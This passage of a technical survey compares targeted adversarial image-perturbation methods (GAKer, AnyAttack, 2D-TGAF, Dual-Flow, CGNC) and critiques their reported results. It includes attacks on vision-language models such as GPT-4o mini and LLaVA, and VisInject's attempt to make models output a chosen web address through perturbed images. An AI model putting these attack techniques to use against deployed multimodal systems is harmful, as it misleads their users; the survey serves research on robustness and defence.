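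SU is an iterative attack and has no training classes, yet its rate was also lower for the 800 classes left out of GAKer's training than for the 200 included in it. SU's rate fell from 42.3% to 35.4% on Qwen-VL and from 46.0% to 42.7% on LLaVA, while GAKer's fell further, from 73.6% to 52.6% on Qwen-VL and from 73.4% to 56.5% on LLaVA. The unseen classes therefore seem to be somewhat harder targets for any attack, but this explains only part of GAKer's decline. GAKer's advantage also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, SU beat GAKer on LLaVA by 46.80% to 41.61%.

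The paper's appendix includes conversations with GPT-4V from March 2024. In the examples shown, the model's replies described the target and denied that the original object was present. These examples show such results are possible, but without a success rate, it is unclear how often they occur.

### Unseen by the generator, known to the surrogate

A class can be new to the generator, to the surrogate, or to the network that encodes the condition. GAKer's 800 classes were new only to the generator. GAKer uses ResNet-50 both as the surrogate that supplies training gradients and as the encoder of the target image at test time, and ResNet-50 had already been trained on labelled photographs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Gonçalves and colleagues, who propose a rival method, argue that this earlier training is largely why GAKer can target the 800 classes at all.

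For their tests, Sun and colleagues picked validation images with a low classification loss to imitate an attacker who chooses clear, unobstructed pictures. Computing that loss requires a classifier that already has the class among its labels. If no such classifier were available, the attacker would have to choose by eye.

If the surrogate already recognises the class, the attacker could use an iterative attack, which needs no generator. On the 200 seen classes, SU averaged 41.7% success over the same seven victims with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, compared with GAKer's 12.8% on unseen classes. Sun's group did not test SU on the other 800 classes against ordinary classifiers, but the answers from Qwen-VL and LLaVA suggest that SU would lose only some of its success on them. GAKer's clear advantage is speed, since it needs one forward pass per image while SU takes 300 steps.

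The abstract instead emphasises an advantage of about 14.13 points over other generative methods on unseen classes. The only other generator in that comparison is C-GSP, which could not have succeeded because it had no information about those classes. The average also includes GAKer's white-box results.

### Classes from other datasets

Sun and colleagues state that their training lets GAKer adapt to classes from different datasets, but they do not test this. Gonçalves and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, with victim models trained on each. GAKer's surrogate was trained only on ImageNet.

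Three of the datasets consist of ordinary photographs sorted into narrow categories. On 200 species of bird, GAKer succeeded in 0.45 to 1.55% of attempts, depending on the surrogate and victim. It reached 0.57 to 1.18% on types of aircraft and 0.16 to 0.48% on models of car. Choosing among the 200 species at random would be right 0.5% of the time, so the best bird results suggest a slight ability to steer the classifier. ImageNet includes many species of bird, which may have helped.

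GAKer did no better on three datasets with only ten classes each. It hit the target in 2.0 to 5.0% of attempts, whereas assigning every image a random wrong class would hit it about 11% of the time. Many images must therefore have kept their correct label, and there is no sign that the others moved towards the target. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, the rate stayed below 1%.

A likely cause of these failures is that the surrogate was not trained to distinguish the target classes. The last layers of an ImageNet classifier mainly encode what distinguishes ImageNet's own classes, so two car models that ImageNet puts in one class may get almost the same feature vector. This may not be the only cause, because these tests are also harder than the ImageNet one in other ways. The bird species, aircraft and cars closely resemble others of their kind, and CIFAR images are tiny compared with the photographs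 GAKer was trained on.

Another possible reason for failure is that the generator steers images towards its training classes instead. Gonçalves and colleagues made 40,000 perturbed images using only the 800 unseen ImageNet classes and examined those that the victim models misclassified. With GAKer and CGNC, about 30% of the errors fell into the 200 seen classes. Random noise gave about 20%, which matches the seen classes' share of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The generators therefore favour the training classes somewhat, but about 70% of the errors were in unseen classes.

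### A guiding image for known classes

*AIM* (2025) also gives its generator a picture of the target, called a guiding image, but uses it to improve transfer to other networks. A "semantic injection module" in the generator uses the picture's content to scale and shift the features of the attacked photograph. Training brings the surrogate's class scores and the features in one of its middle layers closer to those it produces for the guiding image. The paper trains generators for only three target classes and tests no others, so it provides no evidence about unseen classes.

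An independent comparison also casts doubt on the benefit of a guiding image for known classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared AIM with TTP and M3D, two generators that receive no guiding image. M3D trains its generator against two discriminators and reduces the disagreement between them. Over seven ordinary victim models, AIM averaged 28.7%, TTP 36.6% and M3D 61.9%. AIM beat TTP only on two vision transformers, and on one of those by 0.2 points. *AIM*, however, ranks its method above TTP. The rankings may differ because of the choice of targets or training settings, but a guiding image evidently does not guarantee better transfer.

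### Any image as a target

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses target images instead of classes. Its generator is a single decoder that takes the CLIP embedding of any target image, a vector of 512 numbers, and produces a perturbation within a budget of 16. The decoder never receives the photograph being attacked, so each target image has one fixed perturbation that the attacker can add to any photograph.

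Pre-training uses LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, without labels. In each batch, every image serves as a target. The decoder makes a perturbation for it, and the trainer adds that perturbation to a different image from the same batch. CLIP then encodes the result. With $z_i$ as the embedding of target $i$ and $z'_i$ as the embedding of the image that carries its perturbation, the loss is

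$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)}$$

The loss is low when each target is much more similar to its own perturbed image than to the others in the batch. Comparing targets within a batch trains the decoder to distinguish them. A loss that only rewarded similarity could be low even if the perturbations looked much alike, as long as each moved roughly in the right direction.

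The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.07 early in training, which makes the comparison stricter. If a target has a similarity of 0.6 to its own perturbed image and 0.3 to another, the two exponentials differ by a factor of 1.35 when $\tau$ is 1 and about 73 when it is 0.07. The loss therefore soon depends mostly on close competitors, and pairs that are already well separated contribute little.

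Pre-training runs for 520,000 steps of 1,800 images each, covering about 936 million targets, or more than two passes through the collection. GAKer, by comparison, uses 65,000 targets. After pre-training, Zhang's group fine-tunes the decoder for 20 epochs on the task's dataset, optionally adding two surrogates to CLIP.

One test measures how often other CLIP networks match a perturbed photograph with the target image's captions. With the extra surrogates, a caption of the target image ranked first in 12.0 to 14.8% of cases and in the top ten in 47 to 48%. AnyAttack averaged 33.2 to 35.9% over six such retrieval measures, compared with 14.6 to 20.9% for the best earlier attack on each network.

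Much of that lead comes from the extra surrogates. Without them, AnyAttack was ahead by only 0.6 to 5.4 points. On a task that involves judging whether a sentence fits an image, it scored 44.8% with them but 17.5% without them, below the best earlier attack's 24.8%. The earlier attacks did not have the same set of surrogates, so the comparison does not show how much the pre-trained decoder adds by itself. Pre-training does help, since decoders trained from scratch on the final task did much worse.

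Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on two commercial models, using 100 target images. They showed each model a perturbed photograph with the target's caption and asked how relevant the caption was. GPT-4o mini rated it highly or partially relevant in 38% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 31%, compared with 28% and 5% for the best earlier attack. The weakest attacks scored 0 to 2%, so the models rarely rated an unrelated caption as relevant. Counting "partially relevant" as a success is still a much looser standard than requiring a classifier to choose the target class.

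None of these tests uses a kind of object that was deliberately left out of training. The decoder can take a target image that was not in its training data, but it trained on hundreds of millions of web images, and few everyday objects can be missing from them. CLIP also trained on a very wide range of images. AnyAttack therefore avoids most of the unseen-class problem, but does not show how well such a decoder would work for a kind of image missing from both its own training data and CLIP's.

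Conditioning on an image also limits the targets an attacker can specify. Liu and Lao (2026) point out in *VisInject* that AnyAttack's decoder accepts any picture but cannot encode a chosen phrase. They tried to get around this by feeding it images optimised to make vision-language models output a phrase such as a web address. A text comparison of 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and perturbed photographs found that 66.4% of the answers had changed, but only 0.756% contained any trace of the intended content, including two that contained the exact phrase.

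This test is unfair to AnyAttack, whose decoder was trained on natural images. But it shows why counting every changed answer as a successful targeted attack would be misleading.

Like AnyAttack, *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) aims for one fixed perturbation per target image, but it has no shared generator. It optimises each perturbation using a small set of photographs and several image encoders, so that the result works on arbitrary photographs. No target is unseen, because the attacker repeats the optimisation for every new one. AnyAttack requires much more initial training, but then needs only a forward pass through its decoder for each new target.

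## 2025: conditions with spatial structure and flow-based generators

One-hot labels, text embeddings and feature vectors can identify the target class, but they don't record where an object's parts belong in a picture. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, attribute poor targeted transfer to this missing layout information. Their generator, 2D-TGAF, receives a grid of numbers that Stable Diffusion produces for the class. Dual-Flow, also from 2025, keeps CGNC's text prompt and uses Stable Diffusion itself as the generator.

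### The argument for a spatial condition

Liu and colleagues think of a targeted attack as adding features of the target class to an image. They argue that transfer depends on the quality of those features (how complete they are) and their quantity (how much of the image they cover). Classifiers rely on different parts of an object, so a perturbation that lacks one detail may fail against a victim model that depends on it. A label or text vector contains no visual detail, so the generator has to learn all of it from the surrogate, and it overfits to whatever is easiest to learn there.

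Liu, Peng and colleagues begin with one photograph of a trench coat and one classifier, ResNet-152. They give the probabilities in the conference version (AAAI 2026), where they call the method TGAF. ResNet-152 assigns "trench coat" a probability of 1.0. When they mask the buttons, that falls to 0.15 and "lab coat" gets 0.80. When they add sea lions to the picture, "sea lion" gets 0.87, and adding more sea lions raises that to 0.99.

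It is unsurprising that a classifier uses the buttons, or that more sea lions make "sea lion" more likely. The claim is about differences between classifiers, but this test uses only one. Masking buttons visibly edits a clean photograph, which is very different from leaving a detail out of a faint perturbation.

The other examples are enlarged perturbations made with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. For "barometer", the patterns from C-GSP and CGNC lack the pointer and scale markings, while 2D-TGAF's patterns show a pointer. For "fig", the C-GSP and CGNC patterns gather near the edges of the image, while 2D-TGAF's show more figs. These are a few selected pictures, and a classifier may not need the details a person would look for.

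The conference version adds a measurement of quality over 1,000 images, defined as the cosine similarity between a perturbation's features and the average features of real target images. The three generators' scores are close, from 0.61 to 0.67, and three generators that differ in many other ways are too few to show that higher quality causes better transfer.

### From a class name to a grid to a perturbation

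Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of a picture, called a latent, which has four channels on a grid of 64 by 64. A decoder normally turns the finished latent into a visible image. 2D-TGAF skips that decoder and uses the latent as its condition:

1. Stable Diffusion 2 receives a prompt with the class name and a short description, and produces a latent of 16,384 numbers.
2. A convolutional layer and average pooling resize the grid to a quarter of the photograph's height and width, still with four channels.
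3. Three convolutional layers turn the photograph into a feature map of the same height and width.
4. The convolutional fusion module stacks the two grids and mixes the channels at each position.
5. The attention fusion module reweights the channels, lets positions in the photograph exchange information, and then applies cross-attention, with queries from the photograph and keys and values from the latent.
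6. A decoder enlarges the result to image size, and a tanh function keeps it within the budget.

The generator is trained on ImageNet for ten epochs with a cross-entropy loss towards the target. Stable Diffusion runs only once per class, before training, and the generator then loads the saved latent. The condition is therefore still a table with one fixed entry per class, but the entries are much larger than before. An attack still takes one forward pass.

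Cross-attention has more keys here than in CGNC, which supplies a single text vector. For a 224×224-pixel photograph, the resized latent has 56×56 positions and so provides 3,136 keys, which lets different parts of the photograph attend to different parts of the latent.

However, the published equations for this layer include no encoding of position, so shuffling the keys together with their values would not change its output. Unless the code adds positions, the layer treats the latent as an unordered collection of small patches, and the overall layout reaches the generator only through convolutional fusion, which matches each position in the photograph with the same position in the latent.

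Liu and colleagues tested each module by removing it, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Removing convolutional fusion lowered the average over the six usual victims by only 2.7 points and slightly raised success on three transformer-based victims. Removing attention fusion lowered the six-victim average by 12.1 points, to 52.2%, which is below CGNC's 58.4%. Attention fusion also contains more layers, so removing it weakens the network in general. Still, the generator loses little without convolutional fusion, the module that preserves layout, which weakens the argument that earlier conditions fell short because they lacked layout.

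### Masking parts of the perturbation during training

2D-TGAF also masks part of each perturbation during training. It divides the perturbation into a three-by-three grid of randomly sized blocks and sets two of them to zero, which leaves the photograph unchanged in those places, then passes the result to the surrogate. It uses no mask at test time.

This masking penalises a generator that puts all its evidence in one place. If the only convincing sea lion pattern fits inside a single block, the mask removes it in 2 of every 9 training steps. If another block contains a second copy, the mask removes both only when it picks that pair of blocks, one of 36 possible pairs. The generator can therefore lower its loss by repeating complete patterns across the image.

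The number of blocks matters more than Liu and colleagues suggest. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a three-by-three division averages 64.3% on the six victims and a four-by-four division 63.5%. A two-by-two division, which removes half the perturbation on average, gives 56.9%, about three points worse than no masking. Liu and colleagues base their claim that the method is robust to this setting on the two larger values.

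### How much the grid contributes

On the usual eight-class test, 2D-TGAF beat CGNC by 16.11 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 5.89 with ResNet-152. Its 68.9% with Inception-v3 falls just short of the 70.0% that CGNC reaches after separate fine-tuning for each class. The preprint also reports versions of the network with one part changed. These are the averages over the six black-box victims:

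| Generator | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CGNC | 52.80% | 58.40% |
| 2D-TGAF with CLIP text vectors | 62.65% | 59.95% |
| 2D-TGAF with CGNC's masks | 59.67% | not reported |
| 2D-TGAF without masks | not reported | 59.98% |
| 2D-TGAF | 68.91% | 64.28% |

Replacing the grid with CLIP vectors reduces the gain over CGNC by 6.3 points with Inception-v3. The remaining 9.9 points must come from masking, the attention layers or other changes. Switching to CGNC's masks, which use blocks of fixed size, reduces the gain by 9.2 points, more than replacing the grid does.

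With ResNet-152, the grid accounts for 4.3 of the 5.9 points. But the grid without masks beats CGNC by only 1.6 points, as do masks with CLIP vectors, so most of the gain requires both the grid and the masks. Liu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

CGNC used masks only when fine-tuning for single targets, so its shared generator in this comparison was trained without them. Training that generator with 2D-TGAF's masks would have been easy and informative.

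The CLIP ablation may also overstate the value of spatial detail. If the replacement supplied one vector per class, the cross-attention layer had only one key and so nothing to select between. A fairer control would keep the grid's shape and give each class either a fixed grid of random numbers or the latent of a different class. If success stayed high, the gain could not be due to what the latent depicts.

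The conference version gives the same main results but leaves out the CLIP ablation, which is the most direct test of the paper's central claim. It also says all baseline results were reproduced with official code and weights, but its C-GSP figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues published. The 46.4% it lists for DenseNet-121 is the result they reported for DenseNet-201.

### A stronger iterative attack, and purification

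The conference version includes a much stronger iterative baseline than earlier generator papers did. This baseline, Everywhere (2025), is designed to place the target in every region of the image. Its best variant averaged 42.4% on the six victims with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 54.7% with ResNet-152, compared with SU's 4.3% and 12.8%. With ResNet-152, Everywhere beat C-GSP and came within four points of CGNC without training a generator.

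This result somewhat supports the idea that quantity matters, though the variant also uses another technique for improving transfer. The result also reduces the advantage of generators on ordinary victims. The advantage is still large on two adversarially trained victims, where Everywhere succeeded on 0.6 to 1.2% of attempts and TGAF on 27.7 to 39.7%.

TGAF does poorly when a defender first cleans the image with a generative model. DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model, cut TGAF's success on its surrogate, Inception-v3, from 98.2% to 0.9%. With NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, the success rate was 21.9% on the surrogate and 3.5 to 13.6% on nine other networks. Liu and colleagues point out that such cleaning can damage the image enough that the classifier assigns a different wrong label, so a low targeted success rate does not mean that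 the defence restored the correct label.

### Dual-Flow's path towards noise and back

Chen and colleagues presented Dual-Flow at NeurIPS 2025. It builds on diffusion models, which can describe the path between an image and noise by a velocity $v(x,t)$, the rate at which each value in the partly noisy image $x$ changes at time $t$. Time runs from 0 for a clean image towards 1 for noise, so following the velocity forwards adds noise and following it backwards removes it.

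Dual-Flow first takes six steps forwards with the original model and no prompt. It stops at $t = 0.25$ and takes six steps back with a fine-tuned model that receives the target class $c$:

$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\phi(x_t, t, \varnothing), \qquad x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size, $v_\phi$ is the original velocity and $v_\theta$ is the fine-tuned one. If the two velocities were the same and neither used a prompt, the steps back would nearly cancel the steps forwards and return the original photograph. With the fine-tuned velocity, the steps back instead produce a picture with a similar layout and colours that looks more like the target class.

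Fine-tuning uses LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Dual-Flow therefore starts from a network that can already generate images of the target class, while C-GSP, CGNC and 2D-TGAF all train their image-processing layers from scratch.

### Cascading training

Adding noise to a clean photograph would give the model the wrong kind of input for training the return path. The image that reaches a given step depends on what the fine-tuned model did in the earlier steps, and the model changes throughout training.

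Chen and colleagues solve this by updating the model during the return itself. For each photograph, the trainer draws a target, runs the six forward steps, and then does the following at each step back:

1. Compute the velocity and use it to take a normal step to $x_{t-\delta}$.
2. Extend the same velocity all the way to time 0, which gives a rough prediction of the final image, $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$.
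3. Clip that prediction to the pixel budget, pass it to the surrogate and compute the cross-entropy towards the target.
4. Update the added matrices, then continue from $x_{t-\delta}$.

Each step thus trains on images that the preceding steps produced, which is what "cascading" refers to. The surrogate can also evaluate a complete image at every step of the path.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small steps, an update at one time does not raise the loss at the next, because neighbouring times have nearly the same gradient. The proof concerns the surrogate's loss and does not establish that the steps are small enough when there are only six. They also show that there is a smooth path within the budget along which the surrogate's score for the target never falls. That path follows the surrogate's gradient, as an iterative attack does, so neither result explains why Dual-Flow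 transfers well.

### Keeping within the pixel budget

Dual-Flow lets the image change freely during generation and clips it to the perturbation budget at the end. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 16, a final value of 130 is clipped to 116, while a value of 110 stays as it is. During training, only pixels within the limit contribute a gradient, because a small change to a pixel beyond it would not alter the clipped image.

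The unclipped images are almost pictures of the target. Black-box classifiers assigned them to the target class 88 to 98% of the time with either surrogate. Clipping lowered the average from about 94% to 74.0% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from about 95% to 70.8% with ResNet-152. Clipping greatly shrinks large changes but keeps their direction, and much of the target evidently remains recognisable.

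Chen and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the return path close to the original one, but it lowered average black-box success with ResNet-152 from 70.8% to 56.1%. Letting the model change the photograph freely and reducing the changes afterwards worked much better than restricting it to small changes from the start.

### Results on the eight classes

Neither paper compares its method with the other, but both use the same surrogates, victims and budget. Asterisks again mark white-box results, which the averages leave out:

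| Victim | 2D-TGAF, Inception-v3 surrogate | Dual-Flow, Inception-v3 surrogate | 2D-TGAF, ResNet-152 surrogate | Dual-Flow, ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 98.2%* | 90.1%* | 62.6% | 69.6% |
| Inception-v4 | 72.5% | 77.2% | 62.4% | 71.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 63.2% | 66.8% | 44.0% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 61.9% | 77.1% | 97.8%* | 92.4%* |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.3% | 82.6% | 87.9% | 85.7% |
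| GoogLeNet | 66.9% | 73.0% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| VGG-16 | 70.6% | 67.1% | 65.2% | 67.6% |
| Average | 68.9% | 74.0% | 64.3% | 70.8% |

Dual-Flow does better than 2D-TGAF on ten of the twelve black-box pairings but worse on both surrogates, so it seems to rely less on features specific to the surrogate. The gap is wider on the six robustly trained networks, where Dual-Flow averages 62.3% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 66.9% with ResNet-152, compared with 45.5% and 56.7% for 2D-TGAF. When Chen and colleagues repeated their test on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Dual-Flow's averages changed by about a percentage point or less.

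Black-box classifiers also assigned its perturbations, stretched and shown without the photograph, to the target class 55 to 81% of the time, far more often than they did CGNC's.

Dual-Flow's results weaken the case for a spatial condition. It takes the class as text, with no layout, yet it produces fuller target patterns than CGNC and transfers better than 2D-TGAF. A generator that has already learned to generate images can evidently supply the spatial detail itself. Liu and colleagues could still be right that complete features help, but a spatial condition is not the only way to get them.

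### What the ablations leave open

Chen and colleagues tested their training method against versions that add random noise, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The "cascading" version with noise jumps straight to $t = 0.25$ by adding noise to the photograph, then trains along the return path. The "random" version adds noise at a randomly chosen time and trains only there. Each noisy version has two results, because they tried both a deterministic and a random sampler for the return:

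| Training | White-box | Average on six victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading, no noise (Dual-Flow) | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| Cascading, with noise | 68.6% or 74.6% | 40.1% or 46.0% |
| Random time, with noise | 55.4% or 29.2% | 33.0% or 14.9% |

Cascading training helped with either sampler, and avoiding noise helped further. More sampling steps raised success for both cascading versions. With random-time training, success fell quickly as steps increased, which fits the explanation that this model trains on images unlike those it later receives.

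All these versions start from Stable Diffusion, so comparing them does not show how much the pre-trained model contributes. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier shared generators to limited capacity, but Dual-Flow changes the network's prior training and method of generation as well as its size. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to produce a perturbation in one step, with CGNC's loss, would help separate the effects of these changes.

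Prior training probably matters a great deal for Dual-Flow, whose own training runs for 50,000 steps with batches of 8. If each step uses a new batch, that is 400,000 photographs, about 3% of the number CGNC trains on.

### The cost of sampling

With six steps each way, Dual-Flow runs its network 12 times per image, while C-GSP, CGNC and 2D-TGAF run theirs once. Dual-Flow's network, Stable Diffusion, is also far larger than those generators. Chen and colleagues report no timings, so the exact slowdown is unknown, but it must be well above twelvefold. Unlike an iterative attack, Dual-Flow needs no surrogate gradients once it is trained.

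A shorter path may be possible. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a flow-based attack that needs only one network evaluation, because its network predicts the average velocity over the path. It attacks driving systems rather than ImageNet classifiers, so it does not show whether a one-step Dual-Flow would keep its success rate on chosen classes. *AdvFM* (CVPR 2026) instead builds the gradient steps of an iterative attack into a flow. Neither is a direct successor to Dual-Flow on the eight-class test.

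### Only eight targets

2D-TGAF and Dual-Flow report results for the same eight target classes, all seen in training. Neither paper tests hundreds of targets in one generator, so their gains over CGNC may shrink or grow with more targets. Storage would not be an obstacle for 2D-TGAF, since latents for 1,000 classes come to about 16 million numbers. Dual-Flow would have to share its added matrices across all classes, and a rank of 16 might not be enough for 200 classes, though it is enough for eight.

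Neither paper tests an unseen class, though both generators could accept one. An attacker could have Stable Diffusion generate a latent for a new class name, or give Dual-Flow a new prompt. CGNC also accepts new prompts but almost always fails on them. Dual-Flow has a better starting point because Stable Diffusion can already generate many things outside the eight targets. But Dual-Flow's fine-tuning covers only eight prompts, and GAKer needed far more than 50 training classes before it worked well on new ones.

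## 2022 to 2026: what one shared generator loses against one generator per class

None of the ImageNet comparisons below isolates the effect of sharing one generator across target classes, because the shared and separate generators also differ in their loss, output stage, masks or amount of training. Han and colleagues came closest in 2019. They kept the network and the loss the same, and the shared generator performed better, but they used CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and very small images.

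### One C-GSP network against eight CD-AP networks

Yang and colleagues trained one C-GSP network for the usual eight targets and eight CD-AP networks, one for each target. These are the average success rates:

| Surrogate | Tested on | C-GSP, one network | CD-AP, eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | The surrogate itself | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Six normally trained victims | 51.1% | 45.1% |
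| Inception-v3 | Three adversarially trained victims | 36.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152 | The surrogate itself | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Six normally trained victims | 47.0% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Three adversarially trained victims | 31.2% | 14.3% |

The separate networks did slightly better on the surrogates, but the shared network did better on every victim. Yang and colleagues attribute C-GSP's lead mainly to its output stage, so this result doesn't mean that sharing helps transfer.

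Their single-target tests suggest that the output stage could account for C-GSP's whole lead over CD-AP on normally trained victims. Replacing clipping with tanh added 4.4 to 12.9 points in those tests, while that lead, with Inception-v3, ranges from 3.3 to 9.3 points depending on the victim. Eight CD-AP networks with C-GSP's output stage might therefore have matched or beaten the shared network.

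Yang and colleagues also compared C-GSP with eight TTP networks trained against Inception-v3. TTP averaged 46.0% on the six normally trained victims, 5 points below C-GSP. It nearly matched C-GSP on Inception-v4 (65.4% against 66.9%) and was furthest behind on Inception-ResNet-v2 (55.3% against 66.6%). The two methods use different losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a generator either.

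### The same baselines with different numbers

The comparison with CD-AP comes out differently with the figures that Fang and colleagues give for C-GSP in their paper on CGNC. Two victims make the difference:

| Attack | Surrogate | Victim | As first published | In the CGNC paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 66.9% | 46.58% |
| C-GSP | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6% | 36.74% |
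| C-GSP | Inception-v3 | Average of six | 51.1% | 42.7% |
| CD-AP | Inception-v3 | Average of six | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| C-GSP | ResNet-152 | Inception-v4 | 47.6% | 33.33% |
| C-GSP | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 45.1% | 20.28% |
| C-GSP | ResNet-152 | Average of six | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| CD-AP | ResNet-152 | Average of six | 40.7% | 40.7% |

For the other victim models, the CGNC paper gives the same C-GSP figures as the original paper, and repeats the original CD-AP figures throughout. By its numbers, the eight separate networks beat the shared one by 2.4 points with Inception-v3 and 0.2 points with ResNet-152.

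Fang and colleagues probably ran C-GSP again on those two victims and copied the other results. They also tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, where C-GSP trained against Inception-v3 reached 45.3% on Inception-v4 and 36.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2, close to the lower figures. Its white-box rate there was 84.3%, well below the published 93.4%, although CGNC's white-box rate hardly changed between the two sets of images. Their copy of C-GSP may therefore be weaker than the original, or the two groups may have used different versions of the victims.

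Either way, the lower C-GSP figures and the copied CD-AP figures come from different experiments. The original table gives a better comparison of the two methods because the same group ran both.

The validation images give a better comparison of CGNC and C-GSP than the main test, because all the figures for them appear to be new measurements. On these images, CGNC leads by 9.8 points with Inception-v3 and 19.7 with ResNet-152. Its lead in the main test looked doubtful beside the original C-GSP figures, but these results make it more believable, unless the copy of C-GSP was weak.

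Liu and colleagues went back to the original C-GSP figures in their 2D-TGAF paper. In their table, C-GSP beats 2D-TGAF on Inception-ResNet-v2 with both surrogates.

Another mix-up affects the 21.46-point gain that Fang and colleagues give in their abstract for attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. They subtract 64.20% from CGNC's 85.66%, but Yang and colleagues reported 64.2% for a different victim, DenseNet-201. The mistake didn't exaggerate this gain, since CGNC led by 24.1 points on the validation images, where both methods attacked DenseNet-121. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, however, the same substitution gives CGNC a lead of 16.6 points, compared with 8.6 on the validation images.

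The two papers also report different figures for TTP. Eight TTP networks trained against Inception-v3 average 46.0% in the C-GSP paper and 31.1% in the CGNC paper. The different DenseNets explain little of this gap, because it is just as large on the five victims that the papers share. On ResNet-152, for example, TTP's rate is 39.4% in the C-GSP paper and 16.4% in the CGNC paper. A shared CGNC network therefore beats eight TTP networks by about 7 points on the C-GSP paper's TTP figures, or about 22 points on the CGNC paper's.

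### Turning a shared generator into eight specialists

Masked fine-tuning, which Fang and colleagues introduced alongside CGNC, gives a closer comparison because the shared and specialised networks have the same architecture. To specialise a trained CGNC in "sea lion", they proceed as follows:

1. Copy the shared network and fix its condition to the text embedding for "sea lion".
2. Perturb ImageNet photographs as before, but divide each perturbation into patches and set a random selection of them to zero. The mask ratio is 0.2.
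3. Add what remains to the photograph, pass the result to the surrogate and update the copy with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. Continue for five epochs, at the learning rate of the original training.

For a class $c$ with text embedding $e_c$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x + m \odot G_\theta(x, e_c)),\, c\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the random mask, which holds a 0 for every pixel in a dropped patch and a 1 elsewhere. Repeating this for each target gives eight networks, all descended from the shared one. The attacker uses them without masks.

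Fang and colleagues added the masks because fine-tuning alone helped some classes only a little and made others worse. They blame overfitting, partly because the perturbation sometimes concentrates on a few regions of the image. Masking penalises this concentration, as it does in 2D-TGAF.

The table gives average success on the six usual victims. The shared 2D-TGAF network, which Liu and colleagues trained with masks from the start, is included for comparison:

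| Generator | Networks | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 8 | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| DGTA-PI | 8 | 52.8% | 65.4% |
| CGNC, shared | 1 | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned without masks | 8 | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned with masks | 8 | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| 2D-TGAF, shared, trained with masks | 1 | 68.9% | 64.3% |

With Inception-v3, the shared CGNC network matches eight DGTA-PI networks. With ResNet-152, it trails them by 7 points and trails TTP by less than 2. Fang and colleagues compare the per-class methods only with fine-tuned copies of CGNC, not with the shared network itself. They claim that the copies beat previous methods by 15.36 points in black-box success with Inception-v3, but that figure includes white-box results. Without those results, the copies lead DGTA-PI by 17.2 points.

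The eight fine-tuned copies beat the shared CGNC generator by 17.2 points with Inception-v3 and 10.4 with ResNet-152, but these gaps may overstate the loss from sharing. Fine-tuning without masks gains 7.7 and 4.0 points, and adding masks gains another 9.5 and 6.5. More than half of the improvement therefore appears only when masks are added, and a shared generator could also be trained with masks.

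Each copy also received roughly five times as much training on its target as the shared network did. The shared network perturbed about 1.5 million photographs towards each of the eight classes during its ten epochs, and five epochs of fine-tuning added about six million for one class. The remaining 4 to 8 points must be partly due to this extra training, but Fang and colleagues did not train the shared network for longer to find out how much.

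Results for individual classes also don't suggest that sharing lowers success uniformly. Fine-tuning without masks lowered success in 5 of the 16 combinations of class and surrogate. With Inception-v3, it raised success for "swing" from 47.8% to 72.4% but lowered it for "hand-held computer" from 51.1% to 42.7%. Masks brought the latter back only to 49.1%, so the shared network remained the best of the three for that class. If competition between targets were the main problem, a network with only one target should have raised success for nearly all of them.

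2D-TGAF adds to the evidence that sharing one network did not cause most of the 17-point gap. Its single network comes within 1.1 points of the eight masked copies with Inception-v3, but is 4.6 points behind with ResNet-152. It also has a richer condition and more attention layers than CGNC, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. The version with CLIP vectors is closer to a shared CGNC trained with masks. It averaged about 63% with Inception-v3 and 60% with ResNet-152, about 7 and 9 points behind the copies, and those differences still include the effect of the copies' extra training.

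The pattern with ResNet-152 is similar on the six robustly trained victims. The shared CGNC network averaged 51.1% and its masked copies 58.3%, while eight DGTA-PI networks averaged 53.9% and the shared 2D-TGAF network 56.7%.

### 200 classes in one generator

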